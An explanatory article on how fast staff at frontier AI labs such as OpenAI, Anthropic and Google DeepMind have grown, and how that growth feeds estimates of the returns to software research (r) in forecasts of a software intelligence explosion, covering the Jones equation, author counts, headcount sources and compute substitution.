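# How fast researcher labor at frontier AI labs has grown

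## What the growth rate measures and how it enters r

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable AI models, and their research staffs have grown very fast since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Economists and AI forecasters want to know how fast, because the answer bears on what would happen if AI systems took over the researchers' work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems that are good at AI research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of computer chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, progress slows down again, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

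Forecasters can observe how much AI software improved while people did the research and how much the research effort had to grow over the same period, but they have no fully automated lab to study.

Ideally, the growth rate would measure research staff, meaning employees who develop or improve AI models. Often the only available figure is total headcount, which also includes sales and legal staff. The relevant quantity in the theory is effective research labor, which is research staff adjusted for quality, for duplicated effort and for the work that AI systems already do.

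The growth rate of researcher labor is more useful than its level for judging whether automated research would accelerate. A headcount alone is little help, because nobody knows how many researchers a given improvement ought to take. But if research effort doubled while software became four times as efficient, one doubling of effort went with two doublings of efficiency, whether the lab started with 100 researchers or 1,000. Growth rates can also be right when headcounts are too low. A survey that misses half the researchers every year still gets their growth right, though it would not if the share it missed changed.

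The returns to software research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to show why r matters. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the six papers and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before.

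### The Jones equation

Most of this work rests on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. For AI software it reads:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency: how little computing power a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, compared with an earlier year. If this year's models need a third of last year's computing power, A has tripled.
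- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
- R is research input at that moment. It can stand for researchers alone, or for researchers combined with experiment compute, the computing power they use to test ideas.
- δ is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) captures duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, the value that Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume for want of good evidence, doubling the researchers speeds progress up by only about half.
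- β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. At β = 0.25, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate that an unchanged team can achieve by about 16%.

Getting from this equation to r takes a few lines of algebra, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets out. Write g_A for the growth rate of software efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of research input. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

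g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln g_A = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A

Now let time pass. The constant drops out, ln R rises at the rate g_R, and ln A rises at the rate g_A. So ln g_A changes at the rate λ·g_R − β·g_A. If software has been improving at a steady pace, g_A is not changing, and this expression must equal zero:

β·g_A = λ·g_R

Rearranging gives the formula that forecasters use:

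r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

Research input grew just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and the ratio of the two growth rates shows how steeply that difficulty rose.

The threshold at 1 comes from replacing the researchers with AI systems. With a fixed supply of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, so Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* replaces R with a constant times A. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

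A forecaster who only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 1 can therefore avoid estimating λ and β separately, which is hard to do from the available data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that some earlier estimates put λ, the exponent on research input, above 1, which would mean that extra researchers make one another more productive. They call this unrealistic and hope that the ratio is estimated more reliably than λ and β individually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example for the whole economy, with λ = 0.75, β = 2.4, the number of researchers growing 4% a year and productivity growing 1.25%. Dividing λ by β gives 0.31, as does dividing productivity growth by researcher growth, but λ = 1 and β = 3.2 would fit those growth rates equally well.

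The weak point in the derivation is its assumption that progress is steady. Ho and Whitfill find this plausible for AI software but think the evidence is thin, and they suspect that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats the returns to research as central to the question and hard to estimate for frontier AI.

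### Log points and a worked example

The growth rates in these formulas are natural logarithms of the yearly multiple, measured in log points per year. A quantity that doubles every year grows at ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Yearly multiple | Ordinary percentage increase | Log points per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 40% | 0.34 | 25 months |
| 2 times | 100% | 0.69 | 12 months |
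| 2.3 times | 130% | 0.83 | 10 months |
| 3 times | 200% | 1.10 | 7.6 months |

Ordinary percentages give the wrong r at these speeds. If efficiency triples while research input doubles, dividing 200% by 100% suggests r = 2. The right figure is 1.10 divided by 0.69, or 1.58. (At the few percent a year that economists usually deal with, the two methods nearly agree.)

A growth rate of "110% a year" can be read in two ways. As an ordinary increase, it means growth of 2.1 times a year, or 0.74 log points. But some authors write log points as percentages, and then it means 1.10 log points, or three times a year. If efficiency triples each year, r is 1.48 on the first reading and 1.00 on the second. This ambiguity affects a figure that Tadepalli quotes from a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, 110% a year for growth in software researchers. Alongside it, Tadepalli quotes a headcount figure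 of 140% and converts it as 2.4 times a year.

If software progress is held at a tripling each year, r falls as the number of researchers grows faster. If that number doubles each year, r is 1.58. If it grows by a factor of 2.3, close to what forecasters have used for OpenAI, r is 1.32. If it triples, r is exactly 1, which is too low to support the case for acceleration.

Faster hiring counts against an explosion because the progress in this example is the same every time. The more extra research it took to get that progress, the faster ideas must have been getting harder to find, and future AI researchers would face the same difficulty. Adding experiment compute to the research input also raises the denominator and lowers r if compute has grown faster than staff.

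### Current and cumulative input

The definition of r uses cumulative research input, which is all the work done so far, while a staff count measures current input. In Davidson and Houlden's example, 200 people working for a year supply twice as much cumulative input as 100 people working for a year. Doubling a team overnight doubles current input but doesn't immediately change the cumulative total.

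After a long stretch of steady growth, research staff and cumulative research input grow at the same rate, so the distinction between them matters mainly after a sudden change. If research staff had grown at 0.30 log points a year for a long time and the rate then jumped to 0.85, one year later cumulative input would be growing at only about 0.48, because most of the total would still date from the slower period. After three years it would be growing at 0.74.

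Using the wrong rate can change the conclusion. If the true r is 1.5 and, for simplicity, λ = 1, the Jones equation has software efficiency growing at about 0.7 log points a year one year after the jump. A forecaster who divides that by the current hiring rate of 0.85 gets 0.84 and concludes that automated research would fizzle out. After three years the same calculation gives 1.3, which is still too low but above the threshold of 1.

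The lag is longer when λ is below 1. The equation accumulates R^λ, which grows more slowly than R, so new additions take longer to outweigh the old stock. The figures of 0.48 and 0.74 become about 0.40 and 0.61 at λ = 0.6. When growth departs from a steady trend, λ no longer cancels out, so a forecaster needs some estimate of it.

Real estimates of r can have a related problem, which is that the numerator and denominator cover different periods. Tadepalli's growth rate for research labor mostly covers the period from late 2022 onward. Of the four estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli pools for the numerator, three cover roughly a decade from 2012, and the other covers April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli acknowledges the mismatch. If hiring sped up around the release of ChatGPT, dividing an older rate of progress by a newer rate of hiring makes the estimate of r too low.

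### What r decides

In the basic model, r determines whether progress accelerates once AI systems do all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) stresses that full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, because diminishing returns can still outpace a lab's growing workforce.

Software can improve a lot even while progress is slowing. Forethought works through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, these five doublings improve software roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year.

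Those figures don't account for duplicated effort. Davidson and Houlden include it, along with the slowdown from fixed experiment compute, in a parameter they call p, which governs how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. At r = 0.7 and their middle value of p = 0.3, each doubling takes about 9% longer than the one before, compared with 35% in Forethought's simpler case. So λ considerably affects the speed of the change, though not its direction.

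The value of r may also change over time, so an acceleration could begin and then stop. Davidson and Houlden assume that r declines as software approaches physical limits, and Cunningham and colleagues do not treat λ and β as constants.

The r needed for progress to accelerate also depends on compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that experiment compute makes up two thirds of research input. If it does, and it then stops growing, r must be above 3 in their simplest version of the model, with compute counted in r's denominator. If research can't keep growing without more compute, no value of r is enough. Another complication is that many estimates of A concern the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on the compute needed to run one.

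The Jones equation's least safe assumption seems to be that any amount of research can go on at once. As long as λ is above zero, a large enough workforce can produce any rate of progress immediately. Jones wrote the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but forecasters now apply it to a workforce that might grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the assumption could fail because a fast-growing population of AI researchers would do the easily divided tasks first, leaving work that is increasingly hard to divide.

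*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026), a paper for Epoch AI, adds to the model a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test each change, usually over several rounds. Similarly, in AI research, parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another and can combine their results. Trammell calls anything that raises the limit "parallelization technology", such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research input is then limited by the raw input or by this technology, whichever is scarcer.

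The outcome depends on how fast the technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth of research input, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than research input grows but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing growth to keep accelerating.

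This makes r a one-sided test. If software efficiency has grown more slowly than research input, Trammell's model rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, just as the Jones model does. If it has grown faster, an explosion may or may not follow. Historical growth rates can't settle which, because on Trammell's reading of history, a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than difficulty in coordinating them did, so the data contain little evidence about the coordination limit. Trammell instead proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate work.

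## Counting papers and researchers across the field, up to spring 2025

The first forecasters to estimate r for AI software used data from published papers, rather than lab staff counts, in the denominator. The calculation needs data going back about as far as the measurements of software efficiency, and AI companies published no such data for their research teams. Papers are public and list dates and names, so anyone can count how many people published on a subject in a given year.

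Economists had already run into the same difficulty. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) quotes Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who considered including the falling price of light in their 2020 study of research productivity. A price series existed, but they left light out because they did not know how to add up the research behind it, which ranged from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

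### Authors and chess tests

Erdil and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI, estimated r in five areas of software. In four of them, they found relevant papers using the subject labels in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and counted each author once. Computer vision papers had to carry both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" labels. The other three areas counted this way were reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), solvers for the Boolean satisfiability problem (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true) and linear programming (finding the best outcome under a set of linear constraints).

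The fifth area was computer chess. Erdil and colleagues measured research input as the number of tests per day that developers ran on proposed changes to Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with a public record of these tests. This measure is closer to experiment compute than to labor, so the chess result is weak evidence of how many people it takes to improve a program.

Growth rates in the table are in log points per year, and the brackets in the last column show the 5th to 95th percentile range. Erdil and colleagues report input growth only for chess. For the other four areas, it is calculated by dividing their efficiency growth by their simple estimate of r.

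| Area and period | Input | Efficiency growth | Input growth | Simple ratio | Fitted r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, 2013–2024 | Tests | 0.55 | 0.23 | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors | 0.76 | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Satisfiability solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors | 0.35 | 0.08 | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
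| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

The fitted values for the four author-based areas are less informative than their percentiles suggest. Each is based on a single measurement of output, the average growth of efficiency over the whole period. One number isn't enough to determine both λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They started with a deliberately vague prior, under which r had a median of 1 and a 90% range from about 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that measurement. The range narrowed a great deal, but in computer vision and reinforcement learning the median ended up close to the simple ratio of growth rates. Those two estimates are therefore only about as reliable as the author counts and efficiency figures used to calculate them.

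Some of the efficiency figures are weak too. Satisfiability solvers have the highest r and the only author-based range wholly above 1. But the two-year doubling time behind these figures comes from a one-sentence claim in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined that claim with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

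Chess has much better data, with 255 measurements of efficiency and daily figures for tests. With these data they could fit a version of the Jones equation that includes random noise and occasional jumps, choosing the values of λ and β that made the observed history most likely. The jumps matter because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when it adopted a neural network to evaluate positions. The result, 0.83, is about a third of the simple ratio.

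The gap arises because the simple ratio, which divides one growth rate by the other, assumes steady progress. With the fitted values, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, the Jones equation implies that Stockfish's rate of improvement should have been falling by about 16% a year. Efficiency was growing at 0.55 log points a year, but the growth in tests could sustain only about 0.19 in the long run. Nobody can check whether the author-based estimates have the same fault, because a single average doesn't show whether progress was slowing.

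It is also hard to show that a chosen input drives progress at all. Erdil and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, the data should rule out λ = 0, the case in which research input has no effect. The chess data rule it out (p = 0.004), but the US economic data do not (p = 0.13), even over 66 years, because productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely that they can barely be separated statistically. The test can't be applied to the four author-based areas, which have only one data point each. Causation may also run the other way, with people moving into a field because it is already advancing quickly, and Erdil and colleagues did not correct for this.

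### From computer vision to language models

Dividing growth rates was already the usual shortcut. Erdil and colleagues note that Tom Davidson used it in the 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, which modeled how long it might take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

In March 2025 Forethought relied mainly on the fitted values from Erdil and colleagues to judge whether r exceeds 1. It treated computer vision as the most relevant case and the other four as less informative about frontier AI. It also cited a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI suggesting that r was at least as high for language models as for vision. Forethought acknowledged that the number of researchers might be the wrong input, or that the average quality of researchers might have changed.

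Epoch AI weighs the same evidence differently, giving the most weight to chess because its data are best. Chess is also the only area with a central estimate below 1. There is a reasonable case for favoring either computer vision, which uses neural networks trained on large datasets, as language models do, or chess, which has a record detailed enough to test the equation.

Forethought also tried a rough check on algorithms in general. An earlier study of many classes of algorithm found a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. To measure input, Forethought used US employment in computer programming, which grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees, which grew about 25-fold at bachelor's level and 20-fold at master's level. Over 44 years, these increases equal growth of roughly 6% to 8% a year. Forethought divided 28% by 7% to get an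 r of around 4. Calculated in log points, r ranges from 3.4 to 4.4, depending on which input series is used.

Forethought calls the assumptions questionable and advises taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt". The input matches the output poorly, since most programmers don't design algorithms, and degrees measure how many people enter the field each year instead of how many work in it. The 28% is also sensitive to the choice of sample. Close to half of the algorithm classes showed essentially no improvement, so a slightly different sample could have put the median, and with it r, near zero.

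Forethought made two upward adjustments to get from vision to frontier AI. Training efficiency leaves out gains from later steps such as fine-tuning and from techniques that make models run faster, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might raise it by up to another factor of two. This gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. Forethought then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, based on judgment rather than measurement, because with hardware fixed, researchers would lose the extra experiments that new chips had allowed.

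Davidson and Houlden later did the adjustments one at a time, again starting from computer vision:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable (multiply by 2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other gains after training (multiply by 1.45) | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| No new hardware scales to explore (multiply by 9/16) | 1.7 |
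| Returns worsen as software nears its limits, by 2030 (subtract 0.5) | 1.2 |

Some data support the factor of 9/16. OpenAI found that the efficiency of image recognition at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in Epoch AI's analysis. The doubling for capabilities is a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden put the final range at 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three below and above the median of 1.2.

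Only the starting value uses a count of researchers. Together, the later steps multiply it by about 0.85. If the number of vision researchers had grown by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 1.9, the final estimate would be about 1. Starting from the chess value of 0.83 would give about 0.7, well inside the range where progress slows. The median of 1.2 is therefore weak evidence that r exceeds 1, because it depends heavily on one count of authors in one field.

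### Whose labor counts

A count of authors gives a student who publishes one paper on medical images the same weight as someone who designs training methods for the largest models. Forethought guesses that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some form of AI software research, and that the vast majority are not working on the most capable systems. The count also misses engineers who keep large training runs working and never publish. If a lab becomes more secretive, its researchers drop out of the count even though their work continues. Erdil and colleagues describe a similar problem with patents, where changes in the law can alter the number of patents even if the amount of research stays the same.

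Mistakes like these don't affect a growth rate if they stay proportionally the same, but the frontier labs' share of the field has probably changed. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is new, a narrow measure of input often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Suppose a lab grows from 20 researchers to 2,000 in ten years, while the whole field grows from 20,000 to 200,000. The lab's labor grows by 0.46 log points a year and the field's by 0.23. If software efficiency doubles every two years, r is 0.75 with the lab's growth in the denominator, which implies no explosion, and 1.5 with the field's, which implies one.

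The argument for counting only lab staff is that they do the work AI systems would take over, on the models whose progress is being measured. But labs also use ideas from outside. If a lab's staff grew a hundredfold while the outside research it could read grew tenfold, its total input grew less than a hundredfold. Some of its new staff will also have come from universities, where they were already doing AI research, so hiring them moved labor without adding to it. The best denominator would weight each group by how much it contributes to frontier software, but nobody seems to have measured those weights. Lab staff seem the better choice for the period since 2022, though the resulting r is probably somewhat too low because outside research likely grew more slowly.

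Counts of published authors can also grow quickly, however. The computer vision series rose at 0.64 log points a year, or about 600 times over ten years. The number of people working on computer vision is unlikely to have grown that much. More likely, the series started from almost nothing because very few papers in 2012 were labeled as both computer vision and deep learning. A wider definition of the field would have given slower growth and a higher r. None of the five areas is language models, for which Ho and Whitfill later used counts of papers.

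Forecasters also guessed at the growth of frontier labor directly in the 2025 debate over whether a shortage of experiment compute would prevent an explosion. Two of their guesses are given here, neither supported by staff counts. The first is a rough estimate that human labor on frontier AI grew by three or perhaps four orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. That is 0.53 to 0.71 log points a year. Adjusted for researchers' quality and for the limits on working in parallel, the estimate falls to about two orders of magnitude, or 0.35 log points a year. The second guess is lower, at two orders of magnitude over a decade before adjustment and one after it, or 0.46 and 0.23 log points a year.

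The adjustment raises r substantially. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or 1.04 log points a year. Dividing that rate by the unadjusted 13-year figures gives an r of about 1.5 to 2.0, and dividing it by the adjusted figure gives 2.9.

Part of that increase is spurious. The denominator should be adjusted for quality, because a lab that doubles its staff by hiring weaker researchers has not doubled its research input. But the Jones equation already accounts for the difficulty of working in parallel, through λ. If the labor in the denominator has also been discounted for that difficulty, the ratio of growth rates estimates 1/β instead of λ/β, and the threshold for acceleration rises from 1 to about 1.7 at Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6. Multiplying the unadjusted 0.53 to 0.71 by that λ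 gives 0.32 to 0.43, so this discount alone could explain the whole drop to 0.35, without any change in researcher quality.

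## Staff counts at the labs, from summer 2025

From summer 2025, forecasters could replace these guesses with counts of lab employees. The counts come from two kinds of source, whose figures for OpenAI have differed by a factor of two. Most of the counts cover whole companies, not only research staff.

Epoch AI takes the figures in its public database of AI companies from company statements and established news outlets, and avoids proprietary databases to keep its sourcing transparent. The staff table has 51 records, nearly all with a confidence rating. Epoch AI tries to count full-time, permanent employees, but companies don't all count the same way. For example, the figure of 52 people at OpenAI in 2016 comes from a tax return that covers everyone the nonprofit employed during the year, including anyone who had left by December.

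The dates of reported headcounts are also uncertain. Epoch AI points out that a figure in today's news may be months old. To estimate current headcounts at OpenAI or Anthropic, it assumes that hiring has continued at the average rate of the previous six months.

Market research firms such as PitchBook, RocketReach and LeadIQ sell their own workforce estimates. Their methods are often secret but can include scraping LinkedIn and surveying companies. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025) relied mostly on these estimates, which put OpenAI at about 7,400 employees in September 2025. Commercial and press figures for OpenAI agreed until the end of 2023, but after that the commercial figures were about twice as high. Heninger could not explain the gap, but noted that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had cautioned against the higher numbers.

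Later reports support Brown. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relays a Financial Times story, based on two unnamed people, that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026. OpenAI was expanding throughout and is unlikely to have lost two fifths of its staff in six months, so 7,400 was almost certainly too high. It reportedly planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have roughly continued the growth rate of the previous three years. The Information still gave "roughly 4,500" on a page that it last updated in July 2026, so either hiring had slowed or the figure was old.

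The best figures for Anthropic come from its *S-1*, which it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites two headcounts from it, roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives press figures for both companies for 2023. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives quarterly commercial estimates.

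| Company and date | Company documents and press | Commercial estimates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2016 | 52 | |
| OpenAI, February 2023 | 375 | |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | 770 | |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | | about 7,400 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | about 4,500 | |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | roughly 4,500 | |
| Anthropic, start of 2023 | 85 | |
| Anthropic, late 2023 | 300 | 729 |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | about 940 | 1,341 |
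| Anthropic, September 2025 | | about 2,300 to 2,500 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | | 4,747 |
| Anthropic, September 30, 2026 | about 5,300 | |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | | about 6,700 (partly from press reports) |

Revelio's commercial data overcounted Anthropic's staff, but by less over time. Its estimate was 2.4 times the press figure in late 2023 and 1.4 times the filing's figure a year later. By mid-2026 it was about 15% above the level implied by steady growth between the filing's two dates. The commercial data therefore understate growth from late 2024, showing staff increasing by a factor of 2.3 a year, compared with 2.7 in the filing.

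The sources differ even on whether Anthropic's hiring sped up. Revelio's series shows yearly growth rising from 63% at the end of 2023 to 146% in mid-2026. The press figures and the filing together show it slowing, from a factor of 3.3 a year over 2023 and 2024 to a factor of 2.7 a year since.

### Growth rates by source and start date

In their main estimates, Heninger and Kidd find that staff grew by a factor of 2 a year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at Google DeepMind. With Epoch's data, Heninger gets 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic. The last column of the table below shows the r that each rate would give if software efficiency tripled every year and labor were the only input.

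| Company | Data | Yearly multiple | Log points per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company statements and press | 1.7 | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | Mostly commercial estimates | 2.0 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI | Press, February 2023 to March 2026 | 2.2 | 0.81 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic | Mostly commercial estimates | 2.4 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | Filing, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
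| Anthropic | Company statements and press | 3.0 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | Commercial estimates and press | 1.4 | 0.34 | 3.3 |

Estimates of OpenAI's growth differ mostly because they start at different dates. Its headcount grew at about 0.32 log points a year from the end of 2016 to February 2023, and at 0.81 from then until March 2026. Over the whole period, it grew at 0.48, or 1.6 times a year, close to the 1.7 from Epoch's data. Forecasters who start around the release of ChatGPT get 2.2 or 2.3. The later start fits the question better if the measure of software progress also begins then. But growth in cumulative research input lags behind a jump in headcount growth, so even a correct recent headcount growth rate is somewhat too high for the denominator.

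The dates of some staff counts are also uncertain. Heninger and Kidd assigned a count to July 1 when its source gave only the year, and to the start of the month when it gave only the month. Choosing other dates can change a growth rate by 0.4, so OpenAI's could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4 times a year.

Google DeepMind's staff count is hard to compare with those of the other two labs because DeepMind is a division of Google, and many support staff of the kind OpenAI employs directly work elsewhere in Google. Epoch AI also notes that a company's AI division may not include everyone at the company who works on AI. These differences in what the counts include may partly explain DeepMind's slower growth, though DeepMind also started out much larger than its rivals.

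The value of r varies more by company, from about 1 to more than 3, than by source. Labs learn from each other and hire each other's researchers, so there is a case for combining their staff counts. In Heninger and Kidd's figures, the three labs' combined staff grew by 0.57 log points a year, which would make r about 1.9, but that total includes the inflated count for OpenAI.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

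These values of r leave out experiment compute, which labs have increased even faster than staff. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether labs can substitute one for the other. They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. Their labor figures are PitchBook headcounts, which don't separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff, so Whitfill and Wu assume that the research share stayed constant. (Half of Heninger and Kidd's figures for DeepMind come from this dataset, so the two sources are not independent.)

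The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a lab that can use compute in place of people will buy more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to compute prices. Compute and labor are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one achieves little without more of the other.

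Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. Using total research compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The second version assumes that what matters is the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models, so they divided research compute by training compute and got a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the lab also runs more experiments.

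Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could substitute for researchers. But models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If the real input is these experiments rather than raw compute, labs were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

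The value of σ matters more for an explosion than any plausible error in headcount. If the supply of compute is frozen, the threshold stays at r = 1 when σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the threshold rises, because compute keeps a fixed weight in research input and AI workers can increase only the rest. When σ is below 1, research input hits a ceiling however many AI workers a lab runs. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

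Neither estimate of σ is strong. Labs rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

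Errors in headcount would probably make the first estimate of σ too low. If PitchBook overcounted OpenAI's staff in recent years, or if labs hired salespeople faster than researchers, then compute per researcher rose faster than the data show.

### Adding compute to the denominator

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways in November 2025. They first counted papers, as Erdil and colleagues had done for other areas, using those that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. This gave an r of about 1.9, with a 90% interval above 1. They point out that the count misses work in neighboring fields, such as the computer vision research that contributed a lot to residual connections, which language models commonly use.

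For their other method they used data on OpenAI from November 2022 onward and combined labor with compute:

r = g_A / (ε_K·g_K + (1 − ε_K)·g_L)

- g_A is the growth of software efficiency, which they put at 1.1, or a tripling each year.
- g_K is the growth of compute, 1.3, from OpenAI's yearly spending on it.
- g_L is the growth of labor, 0.85, from OpenAI's staff counts.
- ε_K is the weight on compute, 0.67. It means that 1% more compute raises research input by 0.67%.

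If doubling both staff and compute doubles research input, the Jones equation gives the growth rate of research input, which is the denominator of r. Compute contributes 0.67 × 1.3 = 0.87 and labor contributes 0.33 × 0.85 = 0.28, so research input grows at 1.15 log points a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96.

That result applies when both inputs can keep growing. For frozen compute, Ho and Whitfill assume σ = 1, a compromise between Whitfill and Wu's two results. Doubling the workforce then raises research input by only about 26%, because labor has a weight of one third. So r must be divided by three before it is compared with 1, which gives about 0.32. The same correction lowers the estimate from papers to about 0.63.

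OpenAI's staff growth has surprisingly little effect on this calculation:

| Staff growth, log points per year | r with labor only | r with labor and compute | Value to compare with 1 if compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.69 | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 2.20 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

If labor is the only input, cutting its growth from 0.85 to 0.5 strengthens the case for acceleration from modest to strong. With compute included, the same cut raises r by about a tenth. An equal cut in the growth of compute, from 1.3 to 0.95, would raise r to 1.20. Better staff counts therefore matter much more to forecasters who leave compute out than to those who include it.

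The weight on compute is a rough guess. In a competitive market, it should equal compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a 59% compute share. Ho and Whitfill got 75% when they counted only research staff, added equity pay and used a broader definition of research. They used the average of the two shares. As the weight rises from 59% to 75%, r falls from 0.99 to 0.93 and the frozen-compute value falls from 0.40 to 0.23.

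The split between compute and labor in research spending is hard to determine from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026. EconoTimes reports $8.9 billion for compute and infrastructure and $3.2 billion for personnel, which would make compute 74% of the combined total, but these figures cover the whole company, not just research. Payroll is also clearly a bad proxy for the amount of labor, since personnel costs were nearly six times what they had been a year earlier, mostly because of stock-based pay, while headcount in Revelio's data grew about 2.5-fold.

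Ho and Whitfill suspect that their lab-based r is too low because it leaves out university research, though they note that outside ideas may be much less useful if they haven't been shown to work at the scale of frontier models. They also doubt that counting AI workers captures what would drive an explosion. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would change little, and nobody knows whether doubling a researcher's intelligence is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers.

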